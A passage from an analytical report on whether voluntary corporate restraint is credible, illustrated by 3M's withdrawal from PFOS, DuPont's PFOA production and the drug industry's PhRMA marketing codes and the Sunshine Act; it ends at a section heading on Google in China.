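Law enforcement can also make companies do more than the law requires. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that credible enforcement of pollution limits significantly increased both compliance and over-compliance. One reason may be that discharges vary from day to day, so a plant that aims exactly for the limit will sometimes exceed it. A manager who fears a fine therefore aims lower, and the plant's average discharge may look like voluntary restraint even though the manager only wanted a margin of safety.

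### Testing a promise in practice

Outsiders can rarely observe a company's motives or work out its *C*ₛ and *C*ᵢ. They can usually find other evidence of whether a promise is credible, though each kind can mislead.

The most obvious thing to check is how much money the company gave up. But the headline figure may be a poor guide to what a company that did not care would have lost by doing the same, which is what an outsider should ask. General Motors sold its South African business, for example, but the business was unprofitable, so an entirely cynical company might have sold it too. A company can also take a large, real loss to get something in return. In Denicolò's model, the company loses money for a year to get a law that will hurt its rival.

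It also matters whether other people can tell when the promise falls due, as they could with Sullivan's deadline but not with DuPont's "reputable evidence". But a company can choose a precise condition because it is unlikely ever to be met, or because the company controls the number that decides it. Such numbers can be unreliable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when the EPA asked plants to report each year's output as a ratio of the previous year's, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. A vague condition may still be set in good faith, since in 1975 nobody knew what measurement would settle the ozone question.

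King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate a company and impose penalties. Their model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the operators of US nuclear plants run to police their own safety. The institute twice passed its findings on a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. It did not need much power of its own because it could rely on the regulator's. Writing for the Tuck School of Business, King likewise says that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

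However, a judge can assess only what the rules require, which limited both Responsible Care's certifiers and the accountants who checked Sullivan's signatories. It also matters who pays the judge and who can dismiss them.

A promise is more credible if breaking it is expensive. The company in the earlier example would lose 24 by stopping sales of a harmful product. If breaking its promise to stop costs 10 in fines and lost customers, it will break the promise and save 14. If breaking it costs 30, the company will stop selling the product, whatever its managers think about the harm. A high enough cost makes the promise reliable, but it doesn't show that the company is sincere. That is probably good enough for people who live near the plant, though it is little help in predicting what the company will do in matters the promise does not cover.

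A penalty for breaking a pledge matters only if somebody will actually impose it. The cigarette makers' code had fines and the chemical industry's association could expel members, but the people responsible for imposing these penalties worked for the industry. A company can also make a decision hard to reverse by selling its equipment or dismantling a plant. Denicolò notes that a switch to clean technology costs the company more if it cannot switch back. But if the plant was worn out and due to close anyway, the company gives up very little by tearing it down.

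Finally, researchers can check whether the company supports a binding rule. A company that has given something up for the sake of public health should want its rivals to give it up too, because that would reduce the harm further and the company would no longer lose customers to them. Under the pre-emption model, a company holds back to avoid such a rule. Open support for a law is therefore some evidence against pre-emption, but it is no evidence against a wish to raise rivals' costs, since the company in Denicolò's model also wants the law.

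The details of the rule can help separate these motives. Alcoa, for instance, wanted a climate law that rewarded its own past cuts. A company's support is more telling if it backs a version that gives it no such advantage, or keeps backing the law after an amendment makes it more expensive for the company than for its rivals. Outsiders seldom see this, because companies usually endorse a law in general terms and argue over its details in private.

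## 3M's withdrawal from PFOS and DuPont's move into PFOA, 2000 to 2026

On May 16, 2000, the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making the chemicals in its stain repellent Scotchgard. No law required it to, and it had not yet found substitutes for every use. Internal documents that came out in later lawsuits are much less flattering to 3M than the exit itself, which at least one scholar took for an expensive act that only a sincere company would choose.

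### PFOS and PFOA

PFOS (perfluorooctane sulfonate) and PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) belong to the PFAS, a large family of synthetic chemicals with carbon-fluorine bonds. These bonds are so strong that neither chemical breaks down noticeably in nature. Both repel oil and water. Manufacturers used PFOS, and compounds that turn into it, to treat carpets, clothing and food packaging, and in firefighting foam and metal plating. They used PFOA mainly to help make fluoropolymers, the group of plastics that includes DuPont's Teflon.

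The human body cannot break these chemicals down either. *Endocrine Disruptor Potential of Short- and Long-Chain Perfluoroalkyl Substances (PFASs)* gives half-lives in human blood of 5.4 years for PFOS and 3.8 years for PFOA. A person who took in no more PFOS would still have half of it after 5.4 years, so tiny daily amounts add up. Studies have since linked both chemicals to immune, developmental and liver problems and to some cancers, though Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China's air, water and soil*, note that the precise causal mechanisms remain uncertain.

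### The announcement of May 2000

The products 3M abandoned brought in about 2 percent of its nearly $16 billion in yearly sales, or about $320 million. About 1,500 of the company's 71,000 employees had jobs connected with them. In its press release, 3M (2000) said it expected a one-time charge of about $200 million and planned to end most production by December. Charles Reich, an executive vice president, called the products safe and attributed the decision to "our principles of responsible environmental management".

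EPA officials gave The New York Times a different account, saying they had pressed 3M for a solution and would have taken steps to remove the product from the market if the company had not acted. They were worried by a 1998 study in which most of the offspring of rats given PFOS during pregnancy died within four days. 3M replied that the doses had been extremely high. Sloan forwarded the article to colleagues at 3M with a joke about how many hamburgers, wrappers included, a person would have to eat to get that much (Sloan 2000, *The New York Times Article Today about the EPA's Version of Why*).

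The EPA would have struggled to carry out its threat. On the day of the announcement, EPA official Auer (2000) told other governments in *Phaseout of PFOS* that regulation "would have been difficult and time consuming at best". Higgins (2003) explains why in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could ban a chemical already on the market only by showing that it posed an unreasonable risk, after weighing its benefits, the available substitutes and the economic consequences. The agency had far less evidence against PFOS than against asbestos, and a court had struck down its asbestos ban in 1991 even though it had spent nearly ten years and compiled 45,000 pages to justify that ban.

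Higgins concluded that 3M withdrew mainly because it wanted to do "the right thing", since the EPA had no real power to force it to. The company had a good environmental reputation, and it had told the EPA about PFOS in human blood long before, in Higgins's view, the law required it to. Higgins thought liability played only a minor part, because people's exposure was far below the levels that had harmed animals. But exposure would have risen as PFOS accumulated, making lawsuits easier to win.

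Investors did not treat the exit as a sacrifice. 3M's shares rose by $4.125, or almost 5 percent, on the day it was announced, according to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*. They lost about three quarters of that gain over the next two days but were still slightly above their price before the announcement.

### What 3M already knew

Higgins wrote before most of 3M's files became public. In 2010 Minnesota sued the company over polluted drinking water, in a case that produced 27 million pages of documents. Lori Swanson, the state's former attorney general, later described them to Congress in *Testimony of Lori Swanson* (2019). Lawyers in another set of cases cited more 3M documents in the Plaintiffs Executive Committee's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery from Defendant 3M Company* (2022). Both accounts come from 3M's opponents, who picked the most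 damaging pages, but they quote 3M's own memos, and a witness for the company confirmed several of the central facts.

In 1975 two scientists, Warren Guy and Donald Taves, found an unidentified fluorine compound in samples from blood banks in five American cities. They asked 3M whether its products might be the source. According to a company memo, 3M's staff chose to "plead ignorance". That November Richard Newmark, a 3M chemist, compared the scientists' results with ten of the company's chemicals and found that PFOS was the closest match. An internal timeline records that 3M's lawyers urged the laboratory not to release this finding, and Guy and Taves published their paper without it.

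Over the next few years 3M learned that the chemical was also toxic. In 1977 it fed Scotchgard and a coating for food packaging to rats and mice, whose bodies turned both products into PFOS. In a later 90-day experiment, 20 of 28 monkeys died. In April 1979 nine 3M employees flew to San Francisco to show such results to the toxicologist Harold Hodge. He told them that "we could have a serious problem", but somebody deleted the remark from the draft minutes.

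The 1976 law required manufacturers to tell the EPA immediately about evidence of a substantial risk. 3M's witness agreed in 2021 that by 1980 the company had information that PFOS accumulated in the body, was widespread in the public's blood and had killed monkeys. The company had reviewed this information and decided it did not amount to a substantial risk. The Star Tribune's *3M's support for PFAS could cost taxpayers billions of dollars* describes minutes in which an internal committee reached the same conclusion. A month later the committee "urgently recommended" immediate steps to reduce employees' exposure.

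3M finally notified the EPA in May 1998. ProPublica reports that 3M chemist Kris Hansen had tested samples from dozens of blood banks in the late 1990s and found PFOS in every one. Richard Purdy, an environmental specialist at 3M, resigned in March 1999 and sent the EPA his resignation letter. He wrote that 3M had reported PFOS in animals' blood without mentioning that some of the animals were eaglets too young to have eaten anything but fish from remote lakes. This suggested that the chemical was moving up the food chain far from any factory. He called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB", a class of industrial chemicals the United States banned in the 1970s.

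On May 4, 2000, 3M gave the EPA 149 internal studies, the oldest from 1975. Twelve days later, it announced its withdrawal from PFOS. In 2006 the EPA fined the company $1.5 million for withholding studies.

These documents undo Higgins's best argument. 3M waited more than twenty years to tell the EPA, so it deserves little credit for telling it early. The documents don't show that the EPA forced 3M to withdraw, and Higgins's account of the agency's weak legal position still stands. Most likely, 3M knew better than any outsider how much evidence there was, and withdrew once regulators, customers and eventually juries were going to see it. Every further year of sales would have added to the pollution it might have to pay for.

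3M settled with Minnesota in 2018 for $850 million. If it had earned 20 cents on each dollar of the $320 million in annual sales it gave up, the settlement would equal about 13 years of profit from those products. But much of the pollution dated from before 2000, so leaving the business saved 3M only the cost of damage that further production would have caused. Even so, 3M probably gave up much less profit than the lost sales suggest, and staying in the business may have lost it money.

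3M, the world's largest producer of PFOS, did stop making it, both in the United States and at its plant in Belgium, before any government had banned the chemical.

### DuPont starts making PFOA

3M also stopped making PFOA, which DuPont had long bought from it to produce Teflon. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1990s, according to Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001), but now decided to make PFOA itself. Production began in 2002 at DuPont's plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina.

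DuPont already knew about the risk. In 1997 3M had sent it a safety sheet for a product containing a salt of PFOA, with a cancer warning based on studies the two companies had conducted together. Swanson says 3M removed the warning later that year.

3M's withdrawal did little to reduce DuPont's use of PFOA. A fluoropolymer maker needs only a small amount of the chemical and, without a proven alternative, will pay almost any price for it, so other production probably replaced most of what 3M stopped making. When DuPont gave up CFCs, it had expected to sell the substitutes, but it had no replacement for PFOA that it was ready to use.

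In December 2005 DuPont settled EPA charges that it had withheld information about PFOA, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest of its kind in the agency's history, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The settlement did not bar DuPont from making PFOA.

In 2006 the EPA persuaded eight companies to agree voluntarily to cut their emissions of PFOA and related chemicals, and the amounts left in their products, by 95 percent by 2010. They also promised to work toward eliminating these chemicals by 2015. The eight were Arkema, Asahi, BASF, Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, 3M and Solvay Solexis. *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment* notes that they reported significant progress. The agreement set a numerical target and a deadline, which the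 chemical industry's Responsible Care codes did not, and the EPA monitored the companies' progress.

No Chinese company signed it, even though the industrial sources of PFOA had begun to shift after 2002 from North America, Europe and Japan to Asia. China became the largest emitter, according to *Life cycle analysis of PFOA*. Chinese production of PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon, grew from about 1,000 tonnes in 1985 to 52,000 in 2010.

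The agreement also left companies free to switch to other PFAS. DuPont replaced PFOA at Fayetteville with a chemical it called GenX. DuPont's spin-off Chemours later took over the plant, and in 2017 people downstream in Wilmington learned that GenX from the plant was in their drinking water. Other manufacturers moved to PFAS with shorter carbon chains, and researchers soon found rising levels of one of these in water and air. Purdy had warned in 1999 that the replacements 3M was considering for PFOS were "just as stable and biologically available".

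### PFOS production in China

After 3M's announcement, the EPA asked foreign governments and manufacturers to support a voluntary phase-out of PFOS. But according to China's representative at a 2009 meeting in Geneva, some companies in China began mass production in 2003, after 3M and others had stopped, "without fully realizing the harm" (Qian, 2009, *PFOS-related Actions Taken by China*). About half of the output went abroad.

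Lim, Wang and colleagues' *Emission Inventory for PFOS in China* collects estimates of China's production of POSF, the raw material for PFOS. China made 30 tonnes in 2001 and less than 100 tonnes in 2003. By 2006 fifteen companies together were making more than 200 tonnes a year, and one estimate for 2008 is 250 tonnes. The estimates conflict, and for some years it is unclear whether they refer to POSF or to PFOS itself.

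3M had made PFOS on a much larger scale than China did. Its output of PFOS and related substances peaked at 3,700 tonnes in 2000, according to a United Nations risk profile reproduced in Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *ペルフルオロオクタンスルホン酸の危険性の概要* (2009). China's production in 2008 was about 7 percent of that. *Highly Resolved Life Cycle Emissions of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* (Song, Mei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China made 3,601 tonnes of PFOS from 1985 to 2023, slightly less than 3M made in 2000 alone. These figures do not cover exactly the same compounds, but even twice China's output would have replaced only a small part of 3M's.

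The EPA's list of suspected suppliers outside the United States included six plants in Europe besides 3M's, six in Asia and one in Latin America. These plants did not replace 3M's output either. A 2017 study by Zhanyun Wang and colleagues, which Food Packaging Forum summarises, found that most of the world's PFOS emissions occurred between 1958 and 2002 and that emissions then fell substantially.

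Other companies took over little of 3M's PFOS production because most of its customers could do without the chemical. 3M estimated that in 2000 about 2,160 tonnes went into treatments for carpets, textiles and leather, and 1,490 into paper. Makers of these goods could switch to other coatings, unlike DuPont, which had no PFOA substitute it was willing to use. But many of the other coatings were also PFAS, so 3M's exit prevented less pollution than the fall in PFOS suggests.

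Lim and colleagues cite measurements showing that PFOS in people's blood rose in China from the 1980s to the 2000s, while it was falling in the United States. Song and colleagues estimate that China's PFOS emissions grew more than 18-fold between 2000 and 2009, to a peak of about 156 tonnes a year. The peak figure is very rough, with a plausible range of 21 to 569 tonnes. Three quarters of the PFOS released in China since 1985 went into water.

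### The fall of PFOS in Americans' blood

The US government regularly tests the blood of a representative sample of Americans. *Polyfluoroalkyl Chemicals in the U.S. Population* compares 1,562 people tested in 1999 and 2000 with 2,094 tested in 2003 and 2004. Average PFOS levels fell by 32 percent between the two surveys, and PFOA levels by 25 percent. By 2017–2018, PFOS levels were more than 85 percent lower than in the first survey.

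The speed of this decline is strong evidence that 3M's exit caused most of it. 3M had stopped 90 percent of its PFOS production by the end of 2000, about three years before the midpoint of the second survey. With a half-life of 5.4 years, PFOS in the blood would fall by 32 percent in three years if people took in no more. The exact match with the measured decline is partly luck, because people still lived with treated carpets and estimates of the half-life vary. Auer's 2000 estimate of four years would imply a fall of 40 percent. With either half-life, Americans' intake must have dropped steeply soon after 3M stopped.

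The evidence for PFOA is harder to interpret because DuPont had started production by the time of the second survey. Levels still fell, which was possible because most people had probably not been getting their PFOA from Teflon factories, and because 3M's stain and grease repellents could also contain or release some PFOA.

### How the rules caught up

In 2002 the EPA required companies to notify it before making or importing 88 PFOS-related substances, with exemptions for a few uses such as semiconductor manufacturing and aircraft hydraulic fluids. 3M had been the only American manufacturer, so the rules didn't force any existing producer to stop, but they kept others from simply taking its place in the American market. Restricting these substances after 3M had left was much easier for the EPA than banning PFOS would have been while 3M was still defending it.

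The European Union restricted PFOS in 2006. In 2009 governments added it to the Stockholm Convention, the treaty on long-lasting pollutants, but only restricted it, allowing a list of continuing uses. They added PFOA in 2019 and PFHxS, a related chemical, in 2022. China began restricting PFOS in 2014 and, according to *Spatiotemporal Trend of PFAS in Estuarine Sediments*, banned it completely on January 1, 2024. 3M's exit from PFOS therefore counts as overtaken, but a ban took more than 23 years to reach China, where production had grown most.

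Chinese emissions have fallen since, though researchers disagree about how far. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that PFOS emissions dropped by 89 percent between 2016 and 2021, to about 5 tonnes a year, and PFOA emissions by more than 99 percent. Song and colleagues put PFOS emissions at about 70 tonnes as late as 2023. Much of the gap is probably because Song and colleagues counted releases from textiles, coatings and other products already in use, which a ban on production doesn't stop. Ouyang and colleagues left out most of these releases.

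### The second exit

3M kept making other PFAS after 2000. On December 20, 2022, 3M (2022) announced that it would stop manufacturing all of them by the end of 2025, including fluoropolymers, fluorinated fluids and additives. It also promised to "work to discontinue" the use of PFAS in its products by then. Its PFAS sales were about $1.3 billion a year, roughly 4 percent of its total sales.

3M emphasized its principles less this time. Industrial Supply Magazine's *3M to exit PFAS manufacturing by end of 2025* (2022) reported that the company cited "accelerating regulatory trends" and its stakeholders' changing expectations. Its chief executive, Mike Roman, said that "PFAS can be safely made and used". Reich had also called the products safe in 2000. A company facing lawsuits has an obvious reason not to say it is leaving a business because the product is harmful.

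By then 3M faced thousands of lawsuits over PFAS, many of them about firefighting foam. In June 2023, six months after the announcement, it agreed to pay American public water suppliers at least $10.3 billion. 3M had estimated that the PFAS it manufactured earned about 16 percent of sales before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, or a little over $200 million a year. The settlement equalled about fifty years of those earnings. As in Minnesota, the payment was for past pollution, but it showed managers roughly what future pollution might cost.

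In May 2025, 3M also settled New Jersey's PFAS claims, including those over Chambers Works, a former DuPont site (3M, 2025). 3M was paying for claims over pollution at a former customer's plant, which suggests that a supplier can still face such claims long after it stops selling.

3M met its deadline to stop manufacturing PFAS. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026) reported in January that production had ended, and 3M confirms on its website that it completed the exit at the end of 2025. As of 2026 this restraint has survived alone, though the deadline passed less than a year ago.

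3M has done less well on its promise about its products. According to *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026), an assessment by the campaign group ChemSec, 3M still makes thousands of products that contain PFAS. The company can say that it kept its word, because it had promised only to "work to" end the use of PFAS in its products.

Rivals are still free to produce most PFAS. Chemours, the Japanese companies Daikin and AGC, and several Chinese manufacturers continue to make fluoropolymers. *Global inventory of fluoropolymer production plants and their associated PFAS environmental contamination* estimates that 14 million people live within 10 kilometres of a fluoropolymer plant, about 52 percent of them in China and 9 percent in the United States. 3M expects to keep buying PFAS from other manufacturers for some of its products.

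## Drug companies' marketing codes and the Sunshine Act, 2002 to 2026

3M stopped making certain products, but US drug companies, like the cigarette makers of 1964, promised only to give up some ways of selling theirs. A doctor chooses a patient's drug, but the patient, an insurer or the government pays for it. A company can therefore profit by winning over the doctor even when a cheaper drug would work as well.

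Around the year 2000, drug companies courted doctors with sales visits, free samples, dinners, golf and trips. *A National Survey of Physician–Industry Relationships* (Campbell, Gruen and colleagues, 2007) cites a 2001 survey in which 92 percent of doctors had received drug samples and 61 percent had received meals, event tickets or free travel. According to federal guidance in the Federal Register (2003), companies also paid some doctors to listen to sales representatives and sometimes called these payments consulting fees.

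Some of this was criminal. The anti-kickback statute forbids companies to offer doctors anything of value to induce prescriptions that federal health programmes will pay for. In October 2001 TAP Pharmaceutical Products agreed to pay $875 million over its marketing of Lupron, a prostate-cancer drug. Among other things, it had given doctors free samples knowing that the doctors would bill the government for them. A company that stops paying bribes is obeying the law, which this report does not count as restraint. But a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company bought a doctor a steak dinner to induce prescriptions, and most of what the companies' code covered was similarly hard to prosecute.

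### The code of 2002

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the large research-based companies, adopted a marketing code in April 2002. The Senate Finance Committee's staff report *Use of Educational Grants by Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2007) reprints it. Under the code, sales representatives could no longer give doctors golf outings, theatre tickets, gasoline or cash. They could still buy doctors modest meals if they stayed to present information about a drug. The code also allowed pens and notepads with a drug's name on them, and it allowed stethoscopes because they mainly benefited patients.

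The code forbade companies to offer anything in exchange for prescriptions, but it let them pay doctors "reasonable compensation" for consulting and giving talks, and set no maximum. Companies could also provide some entertainment to these doctors. One of the code's worked examples described a company that paid 15 nationally known physicians for advice and met with them once or twice a year at a resort. According to the code, this arrangement appeared to comply.

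PhRMA "strongly encouraged" its members to adopt procedures for following the code but set no penalty for breaking it, whereas the cigarette makers' code had included fines.

Continuing medical education was an early test of the code. Doctors need these courses to keep their licences, and drug companies spent $1.12 billion on accredited courses in 2005, about half of the total cost. The code left the choice of content and speakers to the organisers. But the courses' accrediting body reviewed 76 organisers in 2005 and 2006 and found that 18 had broken at least one of its rules on independence, including one that had let a company help choose the speakers. The Senate staff found that several companies barred their employees from suggesting speakers or topics unless the organiser asked, but organisers that wanted another grant had good reason to ask.

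### How the code acquired legal force

In October 2002 the inspector general of the US health department published draft guidance on how drug companies could avoid breaking the anti-kickback law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2002) reported that the draft treated the code as a good starting point but only a "floor". The final guidance of May 2003 stated that following the code would not give a company legal protection, but would "substantially reduce the risk of fraud and abuse" and help show good faith.

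This gave companies a selfish reason to comply. In 2004, Warner-Lambert paid $430 million to settle claims that it had promoted its epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses, partly by funding supposedly independent seminars. Serono paid $704 million the next year over similar claims about an AIDS drug. Employees had exposed both companies, so an executive could not count on keeping such a scheme secret. Suppose a company earned $5 million a year by giving doctors golf trips, and stopping the trips would cut its yearly chance of a $430 million settlement from 3 percent to 1 percent. It would lose the $5 million but save $8.6 million a year in expected settlements, for a net gain of $3.6 million.

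Several states required companies to follow the code. Ort's *PhRMA Updates its Code on Interactions with Health Care Professionals* (2021) lists California, Massachusetts and Nevada among them. California law also "mandates updates" when PhRMA revises the code, according to a Crowell & Moring client alert, *PhRMA Updates Marketing Code for Interacting with Healthcare Professionals* (2008). PhRMA, a trade association, could thus change companies' legal duties in California, even for companies that were not its members. In these states a binding rule has replaced voluntary compliance, though the industry wrote most of that rule, while elsewhere the code remains voluntary.

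### The revision of 2009

In 2008 a congressional investigation led by Senator Charles Grassley found major financial conflicts of interest among prominent academic physicians. Grassley and Senator Herb Kohl were also promoting the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, a bill to make companies disclose what they paid doctors. That July PhRMA announced a stricter code, to take effect in January 2009. Its president, Billy Tauzin, said the companies had "heard the voices of policymakers", according to NATAP's *Code on Interactions*. The timing suggests that PhRMA was trying to pre-empt legislation, but the code did not stop the disclosure bill.

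The new code banned pens, mugs and other non-educational items. It also banned entertainment for doctors working as consultants or speakers, and restaurant meals with sales representatives. Representatives could still bring lunch to doctors' offices. The ban on restaurant meals did not cover other company employees, and doctors could still eat at a restaurant while a colleague gave a talk the company had paid for.

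Consulting fees still had no cap. For speaking fees, the code called for each company to set its own yearly maximum per doctor "individually and independently". In Vivo Blog's *PhRMA Marketing Code* (2008) explains that PhRMA, as a trade association, could not set the limit itself. Antitrust law was the likely obstacle, as it had been for the cigarette makers and the chemical industry.

PhRMA now asked chief executives to certify every year that their companies had policies to promote compliance, and promised to publish their names. It also suggested an outside check of those policies every three years. Neither the certificate nor the check covers what sales representatives actually do, a weakness the code shares with the chemical industry's Responsible Care audits. PhRMA passes any complaint it receives about a company to that company's own compliance officer.

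### What doctors reported receiving

Campbell and colleagues sent questionnaires to doctors in six specialties between November 2003 and June 2004, more than a year after the first code took effect. They asked what the doctors had received from drug, device and other medical companies in the past year. Of 3,167 eligible doctors, 1,662 answered. *Physician professionalism and changes in physician-industry relationships from 2004 to 2009* (Campbell, Rao and colleagues, 2010) reports a follow-up survey from 2009. The table combines the survey results with figures for individual benefits from *Drug industry ties to doctors weaken as disclosure, gift rules spread* (O'Reilly, 2010).

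| Share of doctors receiving | 2003–04 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Any benefit | 94% | 84% |
| Food or drink at work | 83% | 71% |
| Drug samples | 78% | 64% |
| Reimbursement for meetings or courses | 35% | 18% |
| Any payment for services | 28% | 14% |
| Consulting fees | 18% | 7% |
| Speaking fees | 16% | 8% |
| Tickets to cultural or sporting events | 7% | 1% |

The 2002 code did not try to limit sales visits, and the first survey provides no evidence that it made them rarer. Family doctors met company representatives 16 times a month and internists 10 times, whereas a review of studies from 1982 to 1997 had found an average of 4.4 meetings, though the surveys differed in design. Tickets are a better test because the code did discourage them, and 7 percent of doctors still received them.

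The dates make it hard to credit the 2009 code with the later decline. The second survey took place in May 2009. If it too asked about the past year, more than half of that year came before the new code took effect. Consulting fees also fell by 61 percent, more than most other benefits, though neither version of the code capped them.

O'Reilly reports other possible causes of the decline. Medical schools had begun to ban gifts and paid promotional talks, and more companies and hospitals were disclosing payments. John Mack, a former marketing executive, pointed out that companies hire most of their consultants just before a new drug launches, and fewer new drugs were coming. Thomas Stossel, a physician who defended industry ties, said costly settlements had also made companies wary of working with doctors. Hooked's *Are Physicians Taking Fewer Bribes/Gifts* (2010) notes that doctors may have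 become less willing to admit taking gifts, so some of the decline may not be real.

### Speaking fees, opioids and the revision of 2022

Opioid makers had a strong incentive to break the code, because a few doctors could be worth a great deal to them. In November 2020 Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to three federal felonies. One was a conspiracy to pay two doctors through its speaker programme to get them to prescribe more of its opioids. The payments ran from June 2009, five months after the revised code took effect, to March 2017. In 2019 a Boston jury convicted John Kapoor, the founder of Insys Therapeutics, and four other former executives of racketeering conspiracy. Insys had paid doctors for sham educational talks to get them to prescribe its fentanyl spray, which was approved for cancer pain.

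PhRMA's code had forbidden payment in exchange for prescriptions since 2002, but it allowed speaking fees, and in a company's accounts a fee for a useful lecture looks the same as a bribe. Telling them apart requires finding out whether the talk took place, who came and why the company chose that doctor. PhRMA had no inspectors to do this, so whistleblowers and prosecutors did it, usually years later.

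Two criminal cases cannot show how common such payments were, but in November 2020 the health department's inspector general issued a fraud alert about speaker programmes across the drug and device industries. JD Supra's *PhRMA Issues Updates to Longstanding Code, Addresses OIG's Speaker Program Guidance* reports that companies had chosen speakers based on the business those speakers had brought in or might bring in. They had served guests lavish meals and alcohol, often at expensive venues and often without an agenda. The code had by then required modest meals for eighteen years, so at least some of these meals clearly breached it.

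PhRMA revised the code again in August 2021, effective January 2022. Gonzalez, Ghubej and colleagues (2021), in *PhRMA Code Update*, write that the revision probably surprised nobody who had followed the alert and Novartis's July 2020 settlement with the Justice Department. Ropes & Gray, in *PhRMA Code 2022* (2021), notes that some of the new rules incorporate standards from earlier settlements. Under the revised code, companies should no longer pay for alcohol at speaker events or let a doctor attend the same talk repeatedly without a real educational need.

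PhRMA's current *Code on Interactions with Health Care Professionals* is much stricter than the original. It still includes the example of the 15 nationally known physicians, who now meet at a "luxury" resort, but the answer is now that the arrangement does not appear to comply. Companies may no longer give doctors stethoscopes. They may not advise the organisers of medical courses on content or speakers, even if the organisers ask. The code has become stricter with each revision, whereas the cigarette makers weakened theirs. But companies may still pay doctors to consult and speak, at "fair market value" and up to a yearly maximum for speaking that each company sets itself.

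### The Sunshine Act

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act. It requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, and any ownership stakes that doctors or their immediate families hold in the companies. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which runs the main federal health programmes, publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. Companies began collecting the data in August 2013, and the agency published the first of it in September 2014. Since 2021 the database has also covered payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other staff.

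Companies must report even small gifts. CMS's *Data Collection* sets the 2026 reporting threshold at $13.82 per item, and companies must also report smaller items once a recipient's total for the year exceeds $138.13. Companies submit each year's figures the following February and March, doctors can dispute them in April and May, and CMS publishes them by the end of June.

The Act binds covered manufacturers whether or not they signed PhRMA's code, but it does not limit payments. A company may pay a doctor $200,000 for consulting if it reports the sum and the payment is not a kickback. CMS says on its *Open Payments* page that it does not comment on which relationships may be beneficial or may involve a conflict of interest. It can fine companies for reporting late or inaccurately. According to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026), CMS sent nine warning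 letters, completed four audits and imposed no fines that fiscal year.

Reported payments reached a record $14.67 billion in 2025, up from $13.18 billion in 2024. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* (2026) divides the total into $9.5 billion for research, $1.25 billion in ownership stakes and $3.92 billion in general payments, which include meals, travel, speaking and consulting. General payments were $3.12 billion in 2018 and have since risen 26 percent, about as much as consumer prices, even though anyone can look them up. However, the 2025 figure also includes payments to nurses and assistants, whom the database did not cover in 2018.

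### What disclosure changed

*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) estimates how the law changed company spending, which payment totals alone cannot show. It treats the national roll-out as a natural experiment, because some states already had disclosure laws, and finds that disclosure reduced monthly payments by about 2 percent on average. The effect varied among doctors, and the paper's 2017 draft notes that popular doctors and heavy prescribers kept their high consulting and speaking fees.

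One reason may be that the database is useful to the companies, since each can now see which doctors its rivals pay and how much. In Medical Xpress' *Are disclosure laws the cure* (2019), Manchanda says companies seem to have moved money from less loyal doctors to more loyal ones. Patients seem to have made little use of the database. Kanter and co-authors surveyed American adults just before the first release and again two years later, and found no significant rise in the share who knew whether their own doctor had taken payments.

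Disclosure may still change how doctors prescribe on average, but it seems to have the least effect where a conflict of interest is largest. Massachusetts's disclosure law took effect in 2009, before the national one. In *Let the Sunshine In*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) used insurance claims to compare prescribing there with prescribing in neighbouring states. Prescriptions fell in Massachusetts for all three classes of drug they studied (statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics). Chao and Larkin (2023) followed 5,312 doctors and eight drug classes for four years and also found that Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer marketed drugs than similar doctors in states without disclosure. But the doctors who took the largest payments after the law did not change their prescribing.

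Limits on sales representatives' access to doctors had a clearer effect on prescriptions for marketed drugs. Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 academic medical centres in five states that had restricted representatives' visits and gifts. They compared prescriptions written from 2006 to 2012 by 2,126 doctors there and 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere. Before the restrictions, drugs promoted through sales visits had an average market share of 19.3 percent. The restrictions were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points, about 9 percent of that share, while drugs without such promotion gained share. The effect was statistically significant at only 9 of the 19 centres. Hospitals that adopt strict rules may also have doctors who were already becoming more sceptical.

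A hospital's rule avoids the collective action problem because it keeps out every company's representatives at once. Hospitals also have less to lose from such a rule than companies. By 2009, a student group that graded medical schools' conflict-of-interest policies had given an A or B to nearly a third of 149 US schools.

### The industry's defence

Diane Bieri, PhRMA's general counsel, told O'Reilly that paid relationships help doctors keep up with new data and new uses of medicines. Companies need doctors to run clinical trials, and research made up about two thirds of the 2025 total. According to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026), the American Medical Association also stresses that industry payments don't necessarily imply undue influence. This defence is much stronger for a research grant than for a free dinner, since a company could send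 a doctor the same data without the meal.

Stossel went further, calling the idea that industry ties are unprofessional "insulting" and arguing that the retreat from them was bad for patients. The studies of prescribing cannot settle whether it was, because a fall in prescriptions can be good or bad for patients. Campbell and colleagues note that American doctors underuse some of the drugs that companies promote. Patients and insurers gained if the statins that Massachusetts doctors stopped prescribing were expensive brands with equally good generic substitutes, but disclosure did harm if it left some patients at risk of heart attacks without a statin. Guo and colleagues had no data on patients' health.

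## Google's withdrawal of search from mainland China, 2006 to 2026

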